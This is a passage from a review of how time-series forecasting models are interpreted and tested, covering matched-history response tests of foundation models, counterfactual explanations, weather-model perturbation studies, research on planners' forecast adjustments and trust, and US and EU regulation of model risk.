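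Simpler statistics might identify bad forecasts just as well. The clearest features in Liu and Xie's study tracked slope and volatility, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but a planner can calculate slope and volatility exactly from the demand history. A feature is worth extracting only if it identifies bad forecasts that such statistics miss. Extracting features takes considerable effort, since Mishra used about 100,000 stretches of data to train each autoencoder.

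To claim that a forecast depends on a feature, an analyst needs at least four runs: the original model, the full reconstruction, the reconstruction without the feature, and the reconstruction without a comparison feature that is active about as often. If the warehouse forecasts from these runs are 106.4, 105.9, 104.1 and 105.8, removing the feature lowers the forecast by 1.8 units and removing the comparison feature lowers it by 0.1. The 0.5 difference between the original model and the full reconstruction is the autoencoder's error. When that error is larger than the feature's effect, the analyst should train a better autoencoder before interpreting the feature.

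## Whether forecasts respond correctly to controlled changes

An analyst can also test a forecasting model without looking inside it, by changing its input in a known way and checking how the forecast changes. To judge the result, the analyst needs to know how the forecast should have changed. Nobody knows this for real demand, but the analyst can calculate it for artificial demand generated by a rule they wrote.

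### Matched histories

Suppose the warehouse's planner generates two ten-day histories with the same starting level and the same random noise, but demand in the second rises by one more unit each day. By the tenth day the second history is 9 units higher, and if both trends continue, it will be 10, 11 and 12 units higher over the next three days. The planner runs the model on both histories and subtracts the first forecast from the second. The histories differ only in slope, so the slope must account for the whole difference between the forecasts.

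Yang, Dong and colleagues use this design in *Dynamical Parameters*. They score a model's response as

response = Σ cₜrₜ / Σ rₜ²

Here rₜ is the expected change on day t minus the average expected change over the horizon, and cₜ is the actual change in the forecast on day t minus its average over the horizon. In the example, r is −1, 0 and 1. If the forecast rises by 10, 10.4 and 10.8 units, c is −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the response is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The forecast gets steeper, but by only 40% of the expected amount. If the forecast rose by 10.8, 10.4 and 10 units instead, the response would be −0.4, because a steeper history would have produced a flatter forecast.

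The score is unaffected by any error that is the same every day, and by any part of the change that doesn't resemble the expected one. For example, rises of 11, 9 and 13 units score exactly 1. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an error for the whole shape of the change, which is 0 for a perfect response and 1 for a forecast that doesn't change at all.

Because the history is noisy, even an ideal forecast wouldn't fully reproduce the expected change. The researchers calculate the ideal forecast's response from the true law and every detail of the series except the property under test, then divide the model's response by it. For example, if the ideal forecast's response is 0.8 and the model's is 0.4, the model's final score is 0.5.

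### Nine foundation models

Yang and colleagues tested nine time-series foundation models on thirteen laws, or rules for generating a series, such as a straight line plus noise or a sine wave plus noise. The models usually received 256 past values and forecast the next 16. The main comparison covers seven laws with one adjustable property each, giving 63 model-property pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could recover the property from the model's hidden states, relative to the best possible estimate from the noisy history. They also measured how the forecast responded when the property changed.

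In 42 of the 63 pairs, the probe reached more than 0.95 of the best possible result. But the median response was only 0.46 of the ideal across all 63 pairs, and about 0.61 across those 42. Among those 42 pairs, 20 responses were below half of the ideal, and 5 of the 20 went in the wrong direction.

The table shows three of the seven properties. Seasonal dependence is the weight on the value one season earlier, such as the 0.3 weight on last week's demand in the warehouse's linear rule.

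| Model | Slope: probe | Slope: response | Frequency: probe | Frequency: response | Seasonal dependence: probe | Seasonal dependence: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
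| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Responses differed greatly between models. Across the seven properties, the median response was between 0.78 and 0.85 for each of the first four models in the table, and 0.36 or less for each of the other five. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest model, Time-MoE, is among those five. Even the better models scored no higher than 0.71 on frequency, seasonal dependence or the width of a passing pulse. The median error for the whole shape was 1.06, slightly worse than if the forecast had not changed at all.

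### Reversed trends and a bypass

When the input's trend changed, forecasts from Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL changed in the opposite direction, although probes recovered the slope from the models' hidden states almost perfectly. Probes also classified 87% to 96% of trends correctly, so the hidden states distinguished trends from other kinds of series. Even without a matched comparison, the models' forecasts tended to slope downwards after a rising history.

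An accuracy benchmark could easily miss this fault. The noise in these series had a standard deviation of 10, while the steepest slope was 0.45 units per step. If the true slope is 0.1 and a forecast starts at the right level but falls by 0.08 units per step, its squared error over 16 steps is only about 3% larger than that of a forecast that follows the true trend exactly. The model forecast these artificial series better than a simple baseline in 49 pairs, but its response was still reversed in five of them.

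TimesFM 3 has the opposite combination, a low probe score for slope (0.37) and a nearly perfect response (1.01). When the history has a steep enough trend, the software fits a straight line, subtracts it before the transformer runs, and adds the extended line back to the forecast, so the slope bypasses the hidden states that the probe reads. The software did this for 48% of the test histories, including all of those with slopes of 0.3 or more. With this step switched off, the probe score rose above 0.99. An analyst who relied on the probe alone would have wrongly concluded that TimesFM 3 handles trends badly.

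TimesFM 2.5 is further evidence that hidden states alone don't determine how a forecast responds. It computes its median and mean forecasts from the same hidden states, using a different output step for each, but the trend response was 0.92 for the median and 0.65 for the mean.

### Editing the hidden state

A weak response has two possible causes. The later layers may be unable to produce the right change in the forecast, or the new history may not alter the hidden state in the way those layers require. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues looked for a small edit v to the hidden state that would produce the expected change, by minimizing

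‖Jv − expected change‖² + λ‖v‖²

J is a table of how much each forecast value changes per unit change in each hidden number, and λ penalizes large edits. In the two-unit warehouse network, whose output weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the smallest edit that raises the forecast by 1 adds 1.5 to the sum unit and 0.5 to the difference unit.

When Yang and colleagues made such edits in the real models, the median response was 1.00 and the median shape error was only 0.06. However, they often applied only a fraction of the edit (a median of 11% for seasonal dependence) and scaled up the result. The hidden-state changes caused by altering the history were almost at right angles to the edits, with a median cosine of 0.028. About 99.6% of the squared size of these changes lay in directions that don't affect the forecast, at least when the changes are small. They conclude that the models could produce the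 right response, but that changing the history usually moves the hidden state in the wrong direction.

These figures are less striking given that the forecast has only 16 values, while the edited hidden states contain between 1,536 and 196,608 numbers. At most 16 independent directions can affect the forecast, so even a random change would have about 99% or more of its squared size in directions with no effect. It is also unsurprising that an edit exists for almost any desired forecast, since there are so many numbers to adjust and so few outputs to match. The edits show that the later layers are flexible, but not that the models contain an unused rule for trends.

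The edits for different histories lay mostly in a small shared set of directions, and a median of 16 directions preserved 90% of their effect. This does not establish that the directions are where a model represents slope or frequency, because the median was also 16 when the researchers shuffled the expected changes among histories from the same law. The two versions needed the same number of directions in 51 of the 63 pairs. One reason is that the shared directions reflect how the later layers turn hidden states into forecasts. In the warehouse network, for example, the edit that raises the forecast by 1 depends only on the output weights, so it is the same whether the reason is a trend or a promotion. Shuffling within one law also leaves the targets much alike, since every change of slope adds a straight line to the future values.

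The researchers also trained a simple readout to predict the edit from the original hidden state. The predicted edits had a median response of 0.58, compared with 0.23 for a single fixed direction, so the hidden state contains some information about which edit its forecast requires.

### Real series and the limits of artificial laws

Because artificial series are cleaner than real ones, Yang and colleagues added straight lines and sine waves to real data and checked whether the forecasts continued them. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly transformer temperatures, the response to an added trend was −1.40 when the trend was weak (a quarter of the window's standard deviation) and −0.62 when it was as large as the standard deviation. For sine waves, the response rose from 0.09 to 0.67. Responses to strong trends were much better on electricity use (0.89) and weather data (0.71).

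The negative responses on ETTh1 may not be mistakes. The expected answer assumes that the added line continues, but in a series where temperatures usually return to normal, a good forecaster might expect a slow rise to reverse. We can't check which answer is correct because real data have no known law.

The scores on artificial data also depend on the information used to compute the ideal forecast, which includes details the models never receive, such as the timing of a pulse. Without those details, the ideal response to a change in pulse width falls from 0.98 to 0.77, which would raise Chronos-2's score for that property from 0.62 to about 0.79. The same adjustment makes little difference for seasonal dependence. The thirteen laws also leave out covariates, relations between series, and rules that change over time, all of which matter in retail.

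### Six patterns in two models

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) argue in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* that such tests matter more for foundation models than for models built for one purpose, because a single flaw can affect many users. They compare current practice to testing a drug on patients without first testing it in the laboratory. In their own test, they varied one property at a time in six kinds of artificial series, with 50 versions of the noise. They then estimated the property from the 200 past values and again from the 200 forecast values.

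| Series | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | kept the drift | understated the drift |
| Autoregression with one lag | nearly flat forecast | nearly flat forecast |
| Sine wave | kept the wavelength | kept the wavelength |
| Trend that reverses every τ steps | failed from τ = 50 | failed from τ = 25 |
| Build-up, then a drop at a threshold | mostly kept the pattern | lost the pattern at high thresholds |
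| Fractional Brownian motion (moves that tend to continue or reverse) | too smooth | too smooth |

Jander and colleagues conclude that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay where it is or keep moving the same way. Their evidence is weak because a good point forecast should be smoother than the series. If the lag coefficient is 0.3 and the latest value is 10 above the mean, the ideal forecasts are 3, 0.9 and 0.27 above the mean, and practically flat after that. A coefficient estimated from 200 such values can depend on fluctuations too small to matter. *Dynamical Parameters* avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with futures that contain no new noise. In that comparison, Chronos-2 scored 0.79 for persistence and TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.82, so their forecasts responded to it, but somewhat too weakly.

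Some of the failures may also occur because the history contains too little information. With τ = 100, a history of 200 steps contains about one reversal, which is hardly enough to reveal a regular pattern. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of regime length from that of the number of visible switches. In the threshold test, the published formula makes the series climb by about 0.24 per step, so it would reach only 48 by the end of the history. No model could infer a threshold of 50 or more from that history. The paper reports drops at those thresholds, so the formula may be misprinted.

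These problems don't affect the finding that TimesFM 2.5 understates drift, since drift is the predictable part of a random walk. A planner who expects steady growth has some reason to prefer Chronos-2.

### What history would have produced a different forecast?

A counterfactual explanation starts with a desired forecast and searches for a history that would have produced it, whereas the tests so far change the input and observe the forecast. Suppose the planner asks what would have raised the two-unit network's forecast from 106.4 to 110. Demand of 114.5 instead of 110 yesterday would have done so, as would demand of 105 instead of 96 last week. Smaller increases on both days would also work, so a counterfactual is rarely unique.

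*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) introduced ForecastCF, a method for finding changes to past values that would produce a desired forecast. The user specifies the desired forecast as a lower and an upper bound for each day of the horizon. Starting from the real history, the method repeatedly shifts the past values to move the forecast towards these bounds, ignoring days that already satisfy them. Across four networks and six datasets, the average share of forecast values that ended up within the bounds ranged from 56% to 100%.

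ForecastCF repeats its search for every forecast. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, instead train one network to produce the changes directly:

new history = old history + mask × strength

The mask marks which past values to change, and the strength sets how much to change them. ConTex brought more forecast values within the bounds than ForecastCF did in all 16 combinations of four forecasters and four datasets. With the N-HiTS forecaster on cash-machine withdrawals, ConTex brought 97% of the values within bounds, compared with 52% for ForecastCF. ConTex took 0.007 seconds per history and ForecastCF took at least 32 seconds, but ConTex's changes to the history were almost four times as large as ForecastCF's.

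Anyone can verify a counterfactual by running the forecaster on the new history, which is an advantage over most attributions. But the new history may be implausible, and Voets and colleagues acknowledge that ConTex doesn't explicitly prevent this. A simple alternative is to search past data for a real history with a suitable forecast. This search met the most bounds in 5 of the 16 combinations, though the history it finds may have little in common with the current one.

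Counterfactuals also have limited use for decisions. The planner can't change last week's sales, although Wang and colleagues suggest that a marketing campaign or a price change could produce the altered sales history. The new forecast also doesn't measure the effect of a real campaign. Searching over inputs the planner still controls, such as next week's promotions, would be more practical, but ForecastCF changes only the past values of a single series.

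### Perturbing weather models

In weather forecasting, physics often supplies the expected response. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on about four decades of global weather data. Hakim and Masanam started from an average winter or summer atmosphere and adjusted the model's output so that this state would stay constant unless disturbed. They then added a local disturbance and watched it spread. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the model's training prevents that.

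The disturbances spread in realistic ways. When Hakim and Masanam placed an area of low pressure in mid-latitude air without adding any wind, the model's wind first blew towards it, then turned, and within six hours ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires. Weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic faded, while those more than about 5 hectopascals below normal grew into hurricanes. A strong system also faded when the humidity was set to zero. These tests are convincing partly because they start from the average atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data. However, Hakim and Masanam judged the results mostly by their general pattern and didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

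In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow especially fast, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. Later tests with much smaller disturbances showed that neural weather models lack this "butterfly effect", and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms the finding. Large disturbances grow in these models much as they do in physics-based ones, but small disturbances grow far too slowly.

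The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or 1 hour. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacked the butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Taking 24 times as many steps also compounds a model's own errors, so this comparison alone doesn't prove the explanation. Experiments on a small simulated system are stronger evidence. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecast errors were about seven times those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer steps.

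A more realistic response can therefore come with a worse forecast. The missing butterfly effect may be harmless or even helpful when predicting next week's temperature. But it is a serious fault when the model is run from many slightly different starting points to estimate uncertainty, because the forecasts will stay too close together.

Other studies check whether a response carries over from one model to another. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) searched for starting conditions that would have improved GraphCast's forecasts, much as a counterfactual method does. The new conditions reduced GraphCast's forecast loss by 62% on average, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast, although the gap may also be partly because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the optimized input. *Error Growth Dynamic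 and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a comparison that Hakim and Masanam didn't make, in which researchers find fast-growing disturbances in a neural model and insert them into a physics-based one. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) changes some weather variables in four neural models and tracks how the others respond. The links between variables in the tropics differed from those at higher latitudes, so a realistic response in one region doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

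### Testing a closed model

A matched-history test needs only the model's forecasts, so customers of a closed service such as TimeGPT can run one. The warehouse's planner could generate pairs of histories that differ only in how much busier Mondays are than other days, say 8 units in the first and 12 in the second. From the first history to the second, the forecast for next Monday should rise by about 4 units relative to the other days. If it rises by only 1, the planner knows the service is slow to pick up changes in the weekly pattern, which no attribution of a single forecast would show.

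Testing a model with controlled changes shows whether its forecasts respond correctly, but not why. Only inspecting TimesFM 3's code and hidden states could show that it responds well to trends because of a line fitted outside the transformer. The cause matters when conditions change, because a straight line will keep rising even if the series is about to level off.

A test also covers only the histories and changes that someone tries. For example, the two-unit network would pass a check on last week's demand on some days and fail it on others. The planner should therefore test changes of several sizes on many different histories, including some that resemble the warehouse's unusual weeks.

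## Whether explanations help forecasters and reviewers

Suppose the warehouse's planner has tested a forecasting service with matched histories and knows how it tends to respond. Today the service forecasts 106 units, and the planner must still decide whether to order for 106 or adjust the forecast first. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a common routine, in which software produces a first forecast and demand planners then review and adjust it. An explanation helps if it leads to better decisions about when to adjust and by how much.

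### How planners change forecasts

Researchers judge an adjustment by its forecast value added, the amount by which it reduces the error. If a planner raises a forecast of 106 units to 112 and the warehouse ships 110, the error falls from 4 units to 2. Raising the forecast to 120 would instead increase the error to 10.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled public data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

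Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. A simple correction would shrink the upward adjustments. If demand had averaged only 4 units above the software's forecast when the company raised that forecast by 10, the company would keep 40% of each new increase. This correction requires no explanation of the model, so it is a useful baseline for any explanation tool meant to improve adjustments.

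Adjustments can raise profits even if they do little for accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Allowing overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The merchants may have had information about their customers that the algorithm lacked. Another possible reason is that some errors cost more than others. If running out of a part loses a $50 sale and storing an unsold part costs $2, a merchant who raises the forecast too far may still earn the shop money, though a well-designed inventory algorithm should already account for this.

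Planners may also be able to do less. In *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), a method that limits their involvement performed about as well as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* gives the job of adjusting forecasts to a language-model agent, which can revise them only through a restricted set of actions backed by evidence. Such an agent would at least record its changes, which planners often fail to do.

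### Why people reject a better forecast

People often prefer a human forecast to a more accurate one from a model. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants who had watched a model make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The participants came from a university laboratory and an online job platform, so the results may not apply to planners who use the same model every day.

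Feddersen and Cleophas, who designed the additive retail network HNAM, summarize a review by Burton and colleagues that gives five causes of algorithm aversion:

- People regard human errors as random and correctable but a model's errors as systematic.
- They want some control over the result.
- The model's reasoning doesn't resemble their own.
- Their employer gives them little reason to use the forecast.
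- They have different information or goals from the model's.

An explanation can't do much about the first cause or the fourth. It could help most with the last, because a planner who knows about an event often can't tell whether the forecast already accounts for it. Suppose the forecast for a Monday with a promotion is 128 units, including 20 for the promotion. A planner who sees only the total might add another 20 and order 148. If the forecast is shown as "108 plus 20 for the promotion", the planner can leave it alone, or change the 20 if this promotion is unusually large.

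Older experiments provide some support for showing a forecast in parts. Feddersen and Cleophas describe a 1990 study in which students used a program called GRAFFECT to forecast 68 monthly series. The students first drew a trend, then identified the seasonal pattern in what was left, and repeated this until only noise seemed to remain. Their forecasts were significantly better than forecasts people made without this structure. They also had lower errors than every statistical method in the M1 forecasting competition, but that difference was not statistically significant. However, the students did not judge a model's forecasts.

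A 2022 study by Vössing and colleagues in the hospitality industry is a closer match. Managers adjusted forecasts more accurately when the interface showed which covariates the forecast had used. Vössing and colleagues concluded that the managers had become better at recognizing when their own knowledge could improve a forecast and when to leave it alone. Trust rose when the system showed information about its reasoning and fell when it showed its sources of uncertainty. The drop may be appropriate, since a planner should trust an uncertain forecast less.

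### Greater trust and better-placed trust

Suppose a planner reviews 80 good forecasts and 20 bad ones. Without explanations, the planner accepts 70% of each. One type of explanation raises acceptance to 90% for both. Another raises it to 90% for the good forecasts but lowers it to 30% for the bad ones.

| | Good forecasts accepted | Bad forecasts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
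| Explanation that raises all trust | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 of 100 |
| Explanation that separates good from bad | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 of 100 |

The first type of explanation does not help the planner identify bad forecasts, and the planner catches only 2 of them instead of 6. The number of correct decisions still rises by 12 because most forecasts were good. An experiment that reports only average trust, or even average decision quality, can therefore make such an explanation look helpful. Researchers need to report acceptance separately for good and bad forecasts.

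*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) is a typical study of trust, although it covers Bayesian optimisation (a method for choosing which settings to try next in an experiment) rather than forecasting. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 19 to 95, with and without explanations. Explanations written as rules raised the average score from 56.4 to 59.9, and charts and plain language also raised it significantly. With rules, the average rating for how well people could understand and predict the system stayed at 3.2 out of 5. Some of the rise in trust may have come from practice, since people also rated the system as more familiar. Higher scores show that people trusted the system more, but not whether they would reject a bad recommendation.

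*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, whose results are mixed. In an experiment on stock prices, explanations helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct, which is evidence that their trust was better placed. But in an experiment on image classification, people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the model's accuracy. People could make the same mistake with a forecasting model when a correct explanation looks absurd, as with the two-unit network that raises its forecast because last week was quiet. A comparative study in the same review found that a system's perceived explainability correlates strongly with people's trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy on the task.

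The evidence on catching bad predictions is discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online workers to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Workers who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at anticipating its predictions. But those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The study did not involve time series or professional estate agents, but a planner who has to read seven attributions for each of several hundred products could easily have the same problem.

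Haag, Hopf and Staake regard experiments with human subjects as a slow, costly and subjective way to assess explanations. Their paper *Validating Explainer Methods* (2026) proposes four measures for numerical forecasts that can be computed without people: how well the model fits the data, and how consistent, stable and faithful its explanations are. It demonstrates them on estimates of electricity demand, comparing linear regression with SHAP, LIME and the Explainable Boosting Machine, a model designed to be readable.

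It is sensible to screen explanations with these measures first, so that planners don't have to test ones that misdescribe the model. But the measures can't replace user studies, because an explanation can score well on all four and still lead a planner to accept a bad forecast. Haag and colleagues cite experiments by others in which explanations improved decisions, trust or the acceptance of advice. Of these outcomes, only better decisions clearly benefit the company.

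### What analysts ask for

Research with practising analysts is scarcer still. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhu, Christensen and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark and Microsoft, notes that there is little work on explainability for demand planners. It draws on a 2020 study by Liao and colleagues, who interviewed 20 designers of AI products about what users want to know. The designers reported that users who make business decisions wanted to see how important each attribute was, in plain language, so that they could be more confident in their decisions. This evidence is second-hand, and the wish for confidence it describes is closer to wanting to trust a model more than to wanting to know when to trust it.

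Zhu and colleagues also distinguish users by their expertise. End users who know little about machine learning mainly need explanations to be useful and satisfying, data analysts need them to help with their tasks, and developers need them for finding faults. One display is unlikely to suit all three. A planner might want to see "20 units for the promotion", while a developer wants to know why the network's response to promotions changed after the last retraining.

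*A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024), an opinion piece from a practitioner's perspective, argues that planners should have SHAP or LIME values available throughout the adjustment process. It also cites experiments by Brau and colleagues on integrative judgment learning, a way of combining planners' judgments with an algorithm. This method outperformed ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in companies. The results support using the method, but they provide little evidence about whether SHAP values help.

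Some tools meant for analysts have been built and tested without any reported involvement from analysts. In *Analyst-Driven XAI for Time Series Forecasting*, Barrett, Legg and colleagues (2024) built a tool for telecoms maintenance with a co-author from the network company Ribbon Communications. It combines several forecasting models and uses SHAP to show how much each one contributes, so that an analyst can adjust their weights between forecasts. They tested it on artificial call records with simulated events such as festivals and mast failures. The paper reports no participating analysts and no interviews about their needs, and it suggests a user study as a possible next step.

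The gain in accuracy was also tiny. The table shows root mean squared errors, calculated from the results for ten standard models and six configurations of the tool:

| Dataset | Best single model | Average of ten models | Average of six configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.55 | 9.91 | 9.64 |
| 2 | 8.03 | 8.32 | 8.21 |
| 3 | 9.30 | 9.68 | 9.42 |

Barrett and colleagues report that the best configuration improved on the best single model by 0.03 on each dataset. But only 6 of the 18 results beat the best single model, and on average the configurations did worse. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which model will be best might still do better with the tool than with a model chosen at random.

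### What US bank supervisors expect

A company's planner can use any model that forecasts well, but at a bank, somebody independent of the developers usually has to review the model first. The current US standard is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

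The SR 26-2 guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers ARIMA models and most forecasting networks. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* lists credit, liquidity, capital, loss allowances and forecasting among the uses that matter. The guidance also covers trading models if a bank relies on them for significant decisions.

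Reviewers mainly assess whether the model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor it for deterioration. For assessing design, the guidance says that studying a model's theory may be impractical and that interpretability measures "or benchmarking to other models" may serve better. A bank could therefore defend a neural forecast of deposits without producing a readable rule, by documenting its data and design choices, comparing it with a statistical model and testing it on past dates. But the guidance treats greater complexity as greater risk and calls for stricter review of models that matter more, so an opaque model may take more work to approve.

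Closed models are harder to justify. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, but still expects a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. Matched-history tests would show a bank how a service such as TimeGPT responds, but not what data it was trained on. The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider risks that several models share. If one pretrained network forecasts deposits, loan losses and cash needs, one fault, such as a reversed trend, could affect all three forecasts.

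The scope of the guidance fits forecasting models poorly. A pretrained forecaster that outputs only numbers probably counts as non-generative, even though some of these models sample future values much as a language model samples text. The guidance doesn't cover the agentic systems at the top of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November that does cover such systems. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the ability to explain or trace outputs is one of several factors that examiners may weigh, along with others such as the consequences of a decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

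### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the substantive obligations as otherwise unchanged.

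Whether a forecasting model is high-risk depends on its use, not its architecture. A model used in an electricity grid is high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component. In draft examples from May 2026, the European Commission treats systems that forecast energy demand or consumption as lacking a direct safety function. Day-ahead load forecasts like those in the Karlsruhe study would therefore probably not be high-risk. However, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water does count as a safety component.

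The Commission's example of a system that forecasts grid imbalances is more debatable. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it classes the system as not high-risk because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. The draft is not legally binding, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* points out, so a grid operator shouldn't rely on this example too heavily.

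In finance, Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud. A network that uses two years of account balances to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan would be high-risk, but this provision would not cover one that forecasts the bank's total deposits. Trading is not among the eight areas in Annex III, although other financial laws regulate algorithmic trading.

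| Use of the forecast | US bank guidance | High-risk under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity load | no, unless a bank uses it | probably not, under the draft examples |
| An individual's creditworthiness | yes | yes, from December 2027 |
| A bank's total deposits or losses | yes | probably not |
| Trading | yes, at banks | not a listed use |
| Warehouse demand | no | not a listed use |

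The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, write detailed technical documentation and declare that the system conforms to the law before selling it or putting it into service. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that the documentation will be harder to compile after development. It adds that a company can become a provider without developing anything, for example by putting its own brand on another firm's high-risk system. A company that only uses the system has to assign competent people to oversee it.

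The Act requires more than accurate forecasts, though it doesn't require a readable formula. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy and robustness, which a provider can show through testing. An explanation that makes a loan officer accept every score more readily might seem to help meet Article 13 while worsening the over-reliance that Article 14 addresses.

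Article 86 also entitles people, such as rejected loan applicants, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the decision's main elements. A bank could use Shapley values to report that low balances in March accounted for much of a poor score. But given the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, it couldn't conclude from those values that higher balances would have improved the score. To find out, the bank would have to alter the balances and run the model again.
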